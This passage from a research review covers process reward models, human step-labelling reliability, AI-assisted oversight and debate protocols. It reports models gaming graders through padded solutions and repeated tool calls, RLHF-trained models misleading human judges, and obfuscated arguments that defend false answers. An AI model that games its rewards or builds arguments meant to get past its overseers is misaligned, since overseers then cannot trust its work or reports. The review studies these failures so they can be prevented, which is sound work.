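This successful version used only the verdict because the step marks were hard to turn into a reward. GRPO compares attempts, and the third step of one solution has no counterpart in another. Each formula for getting around this either opened a new exploit or gave no clear benefit. The step marks still affect the verdict indirectly, since the grader writes them first. But the reward is a single judgement of a whole solution by a grader that has read the steps, so the method falls somewhere between process and outcome supervision.

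A comparison of three graders on three of the benchmarks suggests that the benefit came mostly from the grader reasoning about the steps, rather than just marking them. Training used only the graders' verdicts. Average accuracy was 33.5% with a grader that produced nothing but a verdict, 34.0% with one that first marked each step, and 41.1% with one that also explained its marks.

The step marks did help when Rahman and colleagues used them to withhold training on some steps instead of adding reward. Their "selective advantage" method ignores any step whose mark disagrees with the verdict on the solution, so it doesn't punish correct steps in a failed solution or reward wrong steps in a successful one. This raised accuracy on the three benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%. But the model could still game the grader. Without a penalty for extra steps, solutions kept getting longer until the grader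 could no longer follow them. It then marked very few steps as wrong, which left the method with almost no training to withhold.

### When should the step scores count?

Most of the fixes proposed in 2026 keep the step scores but limit when they can influence training. The simplest rule is to count them only when the outcome is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, applied it to models that learn to judge which of two responses is better. Such a model can be right half the time by guessing, and the team found that 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. Under their rule, a wrong choice earns nothing, however good the critique. A correct choice earns 1 point, plus a bonus if the critique makes the same main points as a human's. The team also kept retraining the model that predicts the bonus, because a fixed one became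 less accurate as the judge's writing changed.

However, this rule doesn't help a model that always fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes the problem for agents that use websites. If each useful action earns its own reward, the agent keeps filling in form fields and never submits the form. If the agent gets those rewards only when it submits the form successfully, an untrained agent gets no reward and has nothing to learn from. The paper recommends always applying basic safety and formatting rewards, and making the other rewards depend more strictly on success only once the agent sometimes succeeds.

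VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, uses only answer checks to score attempts at a problem when some succeed and others fail. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails, which leaves GRPO with no differences in answer scores to learn from. Before training, their smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and on 82.9% of those in a harder set.

Most of the benefit came from the switch. Adding it to the reward that had cut the smaller model's MATH-500 accuracy to 14.2% brought accuracy back to 39.6%, about the same as with answer checks alone. The full method reached 41.6%, although another method that used only answer checks scored 44.4%. The full method's gain was much larger on the AMC set, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

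Agrawal and colleagues also proved that their method is unaffected by any trick that shifts or stretches the step rewards of all attempts at a problem in the same way. This guarantee is narrow because each step is credited with its own score plus all the later ones, so an attempt with extra filler can still receive more credit than attempts without it. The switch also lets the PRM determine the training signal on the hardest problems, where the paper's own data show that high PRM scores are the least reliable sign of a correct solution.

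Another fix is to change the weight of the step scores over time. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent earned a process reward for good working habits and an outcome reward for its results. After about 30 updates, the process reward was still rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing anything. Fading the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 solved this problem. The agent then scored 0.568 on three types of task, only slightly above the 0.559 it reached with outcome rewards alone.

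Models can game penalties for bad steps less easily than bonuses for good ones. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) considers an agent that has to show a judge it has tried repeatedly to fix a bug. The agent could run the same test several times without fixing anything, so a program checks for repeated or empty commands and gives each step either −1 or 0, which leaves no positive score to accumulate. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly deducts 0.3 from solutions that go round in circles without reaching the right answer, and gives correct answers full marks however the grader scored the steps. Both approaches work against tricks that the designers have already thought of.

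Most of these repairs make the outcome the final measure again. They check some of the answers, let answer checks override the step scores, or phase the step scores out. This is sensible for training a model on maths, but elsewhere it brings back the incentive to game the outcome measure. The main exception is the grader in *ScalePRM*, which worked without an answer key.

### Larger models and longer runs

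Nearly all of these results come from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those that leading companies train. A larger model might game a grader less because it can earn more reward honestly, or it might game the grader more because it is better at finding weaknesses. Gao and colleagues named the lack of larger models as a limitation of their work. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, tried PRMs on a larger scale and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts.

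*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence on the effect of model size, though not for step graders. In its experiments, a weak language model graded answers to medical questions against a list of criteria, and a panel of other graders provided reference scores. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters received similar final scores from the weak grader. The panel scored the larger ones higher, but all three exploited the weak grader, so the problem wasn't limited to small models. The damage was modest. By the end of training, the panel's scores were between 0.45% and 1.81% below their peak.

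The length of training matters as much as model size. Scoring by the worst step looked stable for 200 updates but failed at 270. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments without format checks, the verdict-only grader seemed to work well until update 400, when accuracy collapsed. A repair that works for a few hundred updates may still fail later if the model learns an exploit that the repair doesn't prevent.

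The successful maths experiments also had graders at least as large as the models they graded. A company training its most capable model has no larger one to use as the grader. It can give the grader more time to think, or have several graders vote, as Rahman and colleagues did when they made their labels. Their results make this worth trying, but a 14-billion-parameter grader's success with a model half its size is weak evidence about whether a grader could keep up with a frontier model. The experiments do establish that adding up step scores, or relying on them alone, fails quickly and often, and that a developer can't count on a grader's accuracy on ordinary solutions to prevent this.

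## How reliably can people judge individual steps?

The people who label steps set the standard for every process reward model (PRM) trained on their labels. But labelers miss errors. They sometimes lack the knowledge to judge a step, and they sometimes reject a correct step because it looks unfamiliar. They also disagree about where a step ends and what makes it wrong. These failures need different remedies. For example, a second labeler may catch an error the first one missed, but can't help if neither has the knowledge to judge the step.

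### Errors that graders overlook

Some of the best data on overlooked errors comes from whole proofs. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges mark 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge is wrong about a share p of the proofs, and their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

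(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This makes p, each judge's error rate, about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the judges' mistakes were mainly on flawed proofs, which made up about 57% of the collection. If every mistake was an overlooked flaw, each judge accepted about 9% of the flawed proofs.

The true error rate could be higher, because two judges who miss the same flaw agree with each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that both judges always get a further 5% of proofs wrong. Their agreement rate could still be 90.4%, but each judge would be wrong about 10% of the time.

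Research mathematics is harder to grade. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 mathematicians to referee 39 AI-written proofs, each in the referee's own field. Referees repeatedly complained that the proofs covered routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some proofs justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. Nearly every step in such a proof deserves a good mark, but the flaw is in the step that takes the most expertise to check.

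*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test set built from proofs that were each read by two or three referees, who often disagreed. The test set's creators dropped one system's proofs and then kept only those on which the referees agreed, which left 16 out of about 30.

People also miss many bugs when they review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid some contractors to plant subtle bugs in AI-written code and others to review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they caught substantially fewer planted bugs than AI critics did. The OpenAI team attributed this mainly to the reviewers making too few comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, such as not knowing a particular software library.

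### Steps that graders lack the knowledge to judge

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same lack of knowledge in mathematics. Its annotators had doctoral-level expertise and had passed an entrance test, and they only had to find the first wrong step in a written solution. They still hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves. This slowed them down and made their labels worse, so the team gave them reference solutions.

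A reference solution helps only if it is right. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them. At first the team thought it had failed several more, but checking with the experts revealed subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a few errors in the International Physics Olympiad's problems and official solutions, which people then confirmed and which nobody seemed to have pointed out publicly before.

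Both cases are about answers and official solutions, not labels on steps. But a grader who compared Astra's work with a faulty solution would probably have marked a correct step wrong where the model had done better than the expert. Chandra and colleagues looked again because two final numbers didn't match, whereas a step label often has nothing to be checked against. Zheng and colleagues even discarded solutions in which the annotators found no error but the final answer differed from the reference. These were few (under 1%) and mostly on Olympiad-level problems. The annotators had probably missed an error in some of them, but in others the reference may have been wrong.

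### Correct steps that look wrong

Most of the evidence on good steps being rejected comes from AI graders. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and two mathematically trained experts overturned three. The judge had compared these proofs with a human proof that covered an extra case, and had counted the missing case as an error even though the statement to be proved didn't require it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automatic grader whose marks on 840 solutions correlated well with those of human experts. However, it was sometimes too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions.

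People who organise human grading clearly expect the same problem. *QEDBENCH* (2026) gave its 48 experts only problems from the fields they published in, and told them to award full marks to any complete proof, even if it differed from the reference solution. This doesn't show how often people reject good steps without these precautions. Some evidence suggests that specialists can recognise a good but unfamiliar argument when they have time to read it. One of the First Proof systems solved a problem about randomly disturbed heat flow differently from the human solution, and the referees were impressed.

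Rejecting sound steps is less dangerous than approving flawed ones, but it still trains the model to take the sound steps less often, including any that were better than what the grader had in mind.

### What counts as a step, or as an error?

Some models write their solutions in many short fragments and others put several arguments in one paragraph, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide every solution into logically complete steps before anyone graded it.

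Steps that follow an error are harder to judge. Suppose a solution finds x = 2 when x should be 3, and then does flawless algebra with the wrong value. Zheng and colleagues avoided the question of whether those later steps are wrong by asking only for the first error. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, told annotators to mark every step that relied on an earlier error as wrong. Under this rule, 42% of the 1,860 steps in their collection were wrong. A rule that gave credit for the valid algebra would have produced a lower figure for the same solutions, so an error rate for steps means little unless the reader knows the labelling rule.

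Annotators disagreed often even when they only had to find the first error. Three annotators checked each ProcessBench solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more, one at a time, until three gave the same answer. The team dropped the solutions that never reached three matching answers, which were about 30% of the total. The table shows how often the first three annotators agreed on the remaining 3,400.

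| Source of problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Three experts who had the reference solution agreed less than half the time on flawed solutions to the hardest problems, even after the team had removed the most disputed cases.

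Graders agree more often on whether a solution succeeds than on what is wrong with it. In *IMProofBench* (2025), pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Many of them were grading outside their speciality, so the benchmark's usual graders may do better. *GTBench* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between two experts on graduate-level proofs about graphs. Their kappa was 0.57 for one set of proofs and 0.52 for another, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two reviewers gave identical scores to only about 45% of 171 answers, even though they used the same rubric.

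For an AI agent, the steps are actions. In *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), two annotators labelled each of 200 runs by coding agents. The annotators agreed most on defects visible in one place, such as a repeated step (kappa 0.77), and less on defects in how the agent organised the whole run. This is awkward for step grading, because it works best on the defects that are already easiest to see.

### How training can defeat a grader who hasn't changed

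A grader's error rate before training can be a poor guide to the error rate afterwards. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 steps, 50 of which are flawed. The graders pass 10% of the flawed steps and 95% of the sound ones. They approve 5 flawed steps and about 903 sound ones, so about 0.6% of the approved steps are flawed. A developer might reasonably be satisfied with that rate.

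Suppose that after training 30% of the steps are flawed, and that the graders pass 60% of those. Out of another 1,000 steps they approve 180 flawed ones and 665 sound ones, and about 21% of the approved steps are flawed. Either change alone would have raised the share to only 3% or 4%. Together they do much more damage because they multiply:

flawed ÷ sound, after approval = (flawed ÷ sound, before approval) × (pass rate for flawed steps ÷ pass rate for sound steps)

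The graders' pass rate for flaws can rise from 10% to 60% without the graders becoming careless. Suppose they always pass 5% of obvious flaws and 65% of well-hidden ones. If one flaw in twelve is well hidden, they pass 10% of flaws overall. If eleven in twelve are well hidden, they pass 60%. Training favors well-hidden flaws because they earn higher marks than obvious ones.

It is less certain that flawed steps would become more common. Results from Agrawal and colleagues suggest this depends on how hard the task is for the model, so the shift to 30% is most plausible on tasks near the limit of its ability.

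Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found something like this with whole answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward that stands in for people's preferences, and gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. This shows that ordinary training can make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, without anyone intending it. But the study used outcome supervision and hurried judges, so it doesn't show how quickly careful step graders would become less accurate.

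### A limited budget of attention

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Ought's essay, doubted that people should spend time on steps at all. If he knows the outcome a machine-learning system was trained to achieve and its training environment, he thinks he can probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Both can fail badly on inputs chosen to break them, but he expects such inputs to be easier to generate automatically for the trained system, and so easier to guard against. He therefore finds it plausible that limited human supervision should go into specifying the outcome better rather than into specifying and improving complicated processes.

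Careful grading is slow, which supports him. Pandit and colleagues had 52 annotators, most of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, grade AI solutions to Olympiad-level problems. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing the grades took another 63, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most about 15 minutes to write one. The solutions averaged about nine steps, so grading alone took roughly ten minutes per step. At that pace, the 800,000 labels that OpenAI collected (on easier problems) would take one person about 65 years of full-time work. Mathematicians have started to treat the effort of checking as part of the result. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, is designed to count the burden of reading an incorrect proof in its evaluation.

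Vendrov's argument is strongest when people can write a good test of the result once and reuse it millions of times, as they can for much software. It is much weaker for Ought's own examples. Nobody can write a test today for a thirty-year forecast, and a system can still game a better specification of customer satisfaction. People also reuse step labels when they train a PRM on them, although the labels become less useful as the model starts to write different kinds of steps.

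One reply is that checking a step is easier than writing one, so a little checking can cover a lot of work. Pandit and colleagues tested this on three AI models and found that the share of its own steps a model judged correctly was almost always higher than the share it wrote correctly. But a model that approved every step would get the same score on both measures, so a higher score for checking shows only that the model rejected more wrong steps than sound ones. Some models in the wider test approved nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B passed 98% of sound steps and caught only 10% of wrong ones, while GPT-5, the best grader tested in 2025, caught 79%. For people, the hesitation of ProcessBench's annotators suggests that checking a hard step takes much of the understanding needed to write it. Computer-checked proofs are the main exception, because a program checks the steps.

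### Do AI critics make people better judges?

The early results were encouraging. In the OpenAI study, contractors who worked with an AI critic wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did by itself. McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a first person had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the critic chose which answers people reviewed in the first group, but directing people to possible problems is a large part of a critic's purpose.

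The team didn't train a model on the improved labels. They also warned that critics might remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones, which could make training worse. Later work supports this concern. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that an AI assistant made people better at checking facts, but that they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. As a similar precaution, Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges AI summaries of possible problems in each proof without a final verdict. The judges said the summaries helped, and their agreement with the AI's own verdicts didn't change significantly.

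*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, with 416 raters and 3,957 items, including agents' plans and possible cases of deception. Three people answered each item, and their most common answer was taken as the group's answer. Unaided groups were right 62.5% of the time, about the same as Claude Sonnet at 65.3%. Human oversight is worth having because people can correct a model's errors, and when Sonnet was wrong, the unaided groups got the right answer 36.7% of the time. This fell to 20.6% when raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. Their overall accuracy barely changed (61.7%), because they did better on the items that Sonnet got right.

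A second kind of help, in which Gemini split the task into subtasks, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but also reduced corrections from 36.2% to 21.8%. In an earlier result from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who answered subtasks without seeing the AI's answers showed no such lopsided pattern. The difference is probably because Gemini answered most of the subtasks itself, including 96% on one set of questions, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work. Splitting a task into subtasks may therefore protect people's judgement only if they do some of the subtasks themselves.

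The most worrying figures for approval in advance concern AI agents' unsafe plans, which groups judged correctly 89.7% of the time unaided, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't show that the assistance caused the differences. Their raters were online workers, not specialists.

### When does more checking help?

If graders err independently, a majority vote reduces errors when each grader is usually right but increases them when each is usually wrong. In the invented example, each grader passes 10% of flawed steps before training, and a majority of three passes only 2.8%. After training, each grader passes 60% of flawed steps, and a majority of three passes about 65%. Requiring all three to approve works better. It cuts the share of flawed steps among those approved from 21% to about 10%, but it also rejects 14%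 of the sound steps.

Even this assumes that graders' errors are independent. If 60% of the flawed steps look fine to every grader, a hundred graders will pass the same 60%. Errors are correlated when they have a common cause, such as a faulty reference solution, a shared AI assistant, the same gap in the graders' education, or a fact that the step doesn't reveal.

People and AI models make somewhat different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, on a scale where 0 means unrelated. Picking the right answer whenever either the people or Sonnet had it would raise accuracy to 78.0%, but nobody has found a reliable way to do this. Across 260 set-ups, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two sources. Models can also share weaknesses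 with the systems they grade. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader based on OpenAI's o3 misjudged 28.9% of o3's own proofs, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% of those from two other models.

Letting a model reason for longer may improve its judgements more than asking it repeatedly. Pandit and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements from one small model barely changed its score, while letting the same model reason at length raised its score from about 60 to 71 out of 100.

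This supports a last reply to Vendrov, which is that people can carefully audit a few randomly chosen steps. Someone with 1,000 minutes can spend one minute on each of 1,000 steps or 100 minutes on each of ten. Training on the smaller sample is noisier, but on average it pushes the model toward the more careful judgements. Audits can also reveal that graders are approving more flawed steps than before. In the invented example, careful auditors who looked at 300 approved steps would expect to find about two flawed ones before training and 64 afterwards.

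Random audits are a poor defence against rare disasters, though. If one step in 10,000 is catastrophic, a million steps will include 100 catastrophic ones on average. People who audit 1% of steps will see about one of those, and the other 99 will go ahead. Giving graders more time doesn't always help them find errors either. The physicists behind TheoPhysEval had worked through their own problems, many of them adapted from their own papers, but they found their mistakes only after an AI gave a conflicting answer.

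## Can steps that each look valid lead to a false conclusion?

Even a grader who never missed an error within a step could approve an argument whose conclusion is false. A step is locally valid if it follows from what comes before it. Step graders check for roughly this. For example, *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process reward models (PRMs) beyond mathematics, scores a step by whether it is correct and logical and follows from the earlier steps. An argument is sound if all its steps are valid and all its premises are true. The argument "All metals sink in water, and lithium is a metal, so lithium sinks in water" is valid but unsound, because lithium floats.

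In a formal proof, checking the steps one at a time is enough. The rules of inference never lead from true lines to a false one, so if the premises are true, every later line is true, including the conclusion. A computer can check a very long proof this way without understanding the proof as a whole.

This works because formal proofs meet four conditions. A step is either valid or invalid, never "probably valid". Each symbol keeps the same meaning throughout, new information can't overturn a valid step, and every premise is written down. Reasoning about medicine, business or policy usually meets none of these conditions, and each missing condition lets steps that look valid lead to a false conclusion in a different way.

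### Four ways for an argument to fail

A grader could reasonably approve every step of an argument that probably contains an error. If an argument has 100 steps, each has a 99% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, then the chance that all the steps are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This figure depends heavily on independence. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 99%, and if no two ever occur together, it is zero.

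In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) described the same problem for authors of books. An author believes each statement in a new book but admits in the preface that some of them must be wrong, because readers found mistakes in the earlier books. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, yet they can't all be true. Makinson tentatively answered that each belief in a set can be rational even if the set as a whole is not. Grading steps one at a time is like checking the statements in the body of the book, and it doesn't produce the doubt expressed in the preface. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) concluded that joining separate conclusions into one is unreliable when the conclusions are uncertain.

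A term can also change its meaning between steps. Suppose someone argues that a drug is worth paying for because it produced a significant improvement in a trial, and significant improvements are worth paying for. In the trial, "significant" means unlikely to be due to chance, but an improvement worth paying for has to be large. If the two uses are forty steps apart, a grader who looks at a few steps at a time may never compare them.

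Sometimes every statement in an argument is true, but the argument leaves out contrary evidence. Suppose someone asks Ought's research assistant about iron supplements, and it cites three trials in which the supplements reduced fatigue. It describes all three accurately but doesn't mention nine others that found no effect. A grader checking each step would find no false one to mark.

Finally, several steps can rest on one unexamined assumption. Suppose an engineer uses three methods to estimate how much weight a foundation can bear, and the results agree. All three methods use the same figure for the strength of the soil, which comes from a survey of the site next door. If each method had an independent 10% chance of being badly wrong, all three would be wrong together only 0.1% of the time. But if the 10% risk is in the soil figure, they will all be wrong together 10% of the time, and their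 agreement is no reassurance. (Plans can fail in a similar way, when their actions are harmful only in combination.)

### How often do answers and reasoning come apart?

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions that three leading models of the time wrote to 79 hard physics questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in about three-quarters of the solutions, and AI models debated where it was in all of them. The lead author then settled the disagreements without knowing who had proposed each label.

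| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

The zero is good news for process supervision, because it means that every wrong answer came with a step that a good enough grader could have marked as wrong. However, the people and models who labeled the steps knew the correct answers, so they had a reason to keep looking for an error when a solution had gone wrong. The team had also removed badly posed questions, and physics problems that state all the relevant facts leave little room for missing evidence or for terms that change meaning between steps.

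In 22 of the 24 right answers with a false step, the model repaired the error, made it while exploring or in a side remark, or made a slip that didn't affect the answer. The other two had a real failure in the argument for the answer. For one of these two, the question asked, in part, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model explained why the amplitude, a different quantity, would go down, and so gave the right answer for the wrong reason.

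A model's steps and its final answer more often differ in correctness when it reasons from documents. In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), annotators checked each step of 437 answers against the source text. Of the answers with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% were still right, while some answers were wrong even though the text supported every step. The team chose answers on which AI judges had disagreed, so these results don't show how common either case is in ordinary use. The labels include a category for steps that wrongly claim information is missing from the text, but a step that merely omits that information would pass because it makes no false claim.

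A solution can also score well on many of its steps and still reach a wrong answer. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, models' solutions with wrong final answers contained far more of the correct intermediate results than chance would explain.

### Do graders check the argument or its appearance?

Xu, Dong and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) tested what reward models rely on by changing their input. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, they removed the question, replaced it with a different one, or cut half of each solution, then had the reward model choose the best of several solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks for two PRMs. One chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, and the other chose among eight from a 1-billion-parameter model.

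| What the PRM saw | 7-billion model | 1-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no choice) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Full solution, no question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| Full solution, wrong question | 65.4% | 23.2% |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6% | 29.7% |

Removing the question reduced the benefit of using a PRM by only about a fifth. Xu and colleagues concluded that reward models mostly check whether a solution is self-consistent, not whether it solves the problem. This would be a serious weakness, because a solution that uses a radius as the diameter in its first line and makes no other errors is self-consistent but wrong.

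But the title overstates the experiments' results. Solutions usually repeat the facts they use, so a PRM can often infer the question. The PRMs also did worse with the wrong question than with none, and for the smaller model, worse than making no choice at all. They must therefore have been comparing the solution with the question when they had one. In a separate test, changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than deleting the question did. Xu and colleagues also used only the PRMs' score for the last step, so their results reveal little about how the PRMs judged earlier steps.

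### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

These failures can happen by accident, but someone can also build them into an argument on purpose. Researchers discovered how effective this can be while testing debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't answer themselves. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person judges who won. The debaters break an answer into smaller claims, pick one they disagree about, and repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check. Researchers hoped that people could trust a huge argument after checking a tiny part of it, because an honest debater would lead them to any flaw.

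*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials of debate in which people played all the roles, using physics problems that were hard for the judges. The team found fixes for several dishonest tactics. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The fix was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement. Since people can't be copied, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point took the copy's place. Other debaters made true claims that gave a misleading impression, so the team let opponents dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

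The team had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often defend a false answer with a large argument containing a fatal error that neither side could find, even though both knew the answer was wrong.

They illustrated this with formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend F, which is false. The debater picks another statement, A, which has a 50% chance of being true as far as either side knows, and makes two claims:

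- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these imply F. Exactly one of them is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can then defend each claim the same way. To defend A, for example, the debater picks a new statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims. One is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

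An honest opponent can say only that each claim has about a 99.9% chance of being true. This is an extreme version of the preface paradox. Multiplying the 1,024 probabilities, as if the errors were independent, gives a 37% chance that every claim is true, but the real chance is zero because at least one claim is false.

In the physics debates, the trick was to pick a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, would have about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong, and sounded like something an honest debater would say. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

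Continuing to split the argument doesn't help, because someone must say which part contains the flaw in each round, and nobody knows. If the honest debater guesses between two parts for ten rounds, the debate will reach the false claim about once in 1,024 attempts. Judges could refuse to trust any argument that large, but some honest arguments are just as large, and a dishonest opponent can always object that they probably contain a mistake. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be right. Checking every step would settle the matter, but it would also make the debate unnecessary. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

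Task decomposition has the same weakness if the system chooses how to divide the task, because it can split an easy question into parts that nobody can answer reliably. Step-by-step grading would give the 1,024 claims nearly full marks. But the debaters in these trials were people trying to win, whereas a model trained on step scores would have to find the tactic by trial and error.

### Prover-estimator debate

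*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes new debate rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers a question and splits the answer into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims, taking into account how they depend on one another. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, says which, and splits that subclaim in turn.

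The rules reward the prover for catching the estimator in an inconsistency. Each round compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims:

prover's reward = weight × direction × (implied probability − stated probability)

The direction is +1 if the prover labelled the stated probability too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the implied probability. The prover also earns a small reward at the start, which is larger the more the estimator agrees with the prover's answer.

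These rules make the 1,024 claims useless to a dishonest prover. The estimator can rate F as false, exactly one of the first two claims as false, and each of the two as equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent, and the prover can't exploit them because it doesn't know which claim is false either. The same is true in every later round. Because the estimator gives probabilities for combinations of claims, it can represent that each claim is probably true but at least one is false, which separate step scores can't do.

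A dishonest estimator could abuse this freedom by spreading small doubts across a true argument. Honest provers are therefore safe only if their arguments are stable. An argument is stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly,

probability that the conclusion comes out wrong ≤ ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies did. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would defeat the claim. If a random quarter of them fail, each has a 25% chance of failing and the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, one failure at random is enough. Each step then has only a 1% chance of failing, so ρ is 100.

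The theorem has two parts. First, a prover that can answer every subclaim correctly and split the question in a stable way can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. Here d measures how many times the debate splits a claim. Second, for any prover, even one whose arguments are unstable or obfuscated, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward to little more than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly. Against that estimator, a prover that is right 60% of the time can earn only slightly more than 60% of what an honest one can secure. Training both systems to do well should therefore push the prover towards correct answers.

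The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, not for each one, and it assumes that the final human judgement is right. The estimator also needs much more computation as the number of subclaims per split grows. Going from two subclaims to ten raises one factor in the amount of computation from 64 to about a billion. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method of building one requires knowing the true answers, so training would have to find one some other way. Three of the current authors found and fixed an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

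The new rules remove the incentive to obfuscate. Their biggest limit is that honest provers lose when the only argument they can give is unstable. Many long chains in which every step matters are unstable, and these are the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano couldn't tell apart from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and their own method for less precise ones.

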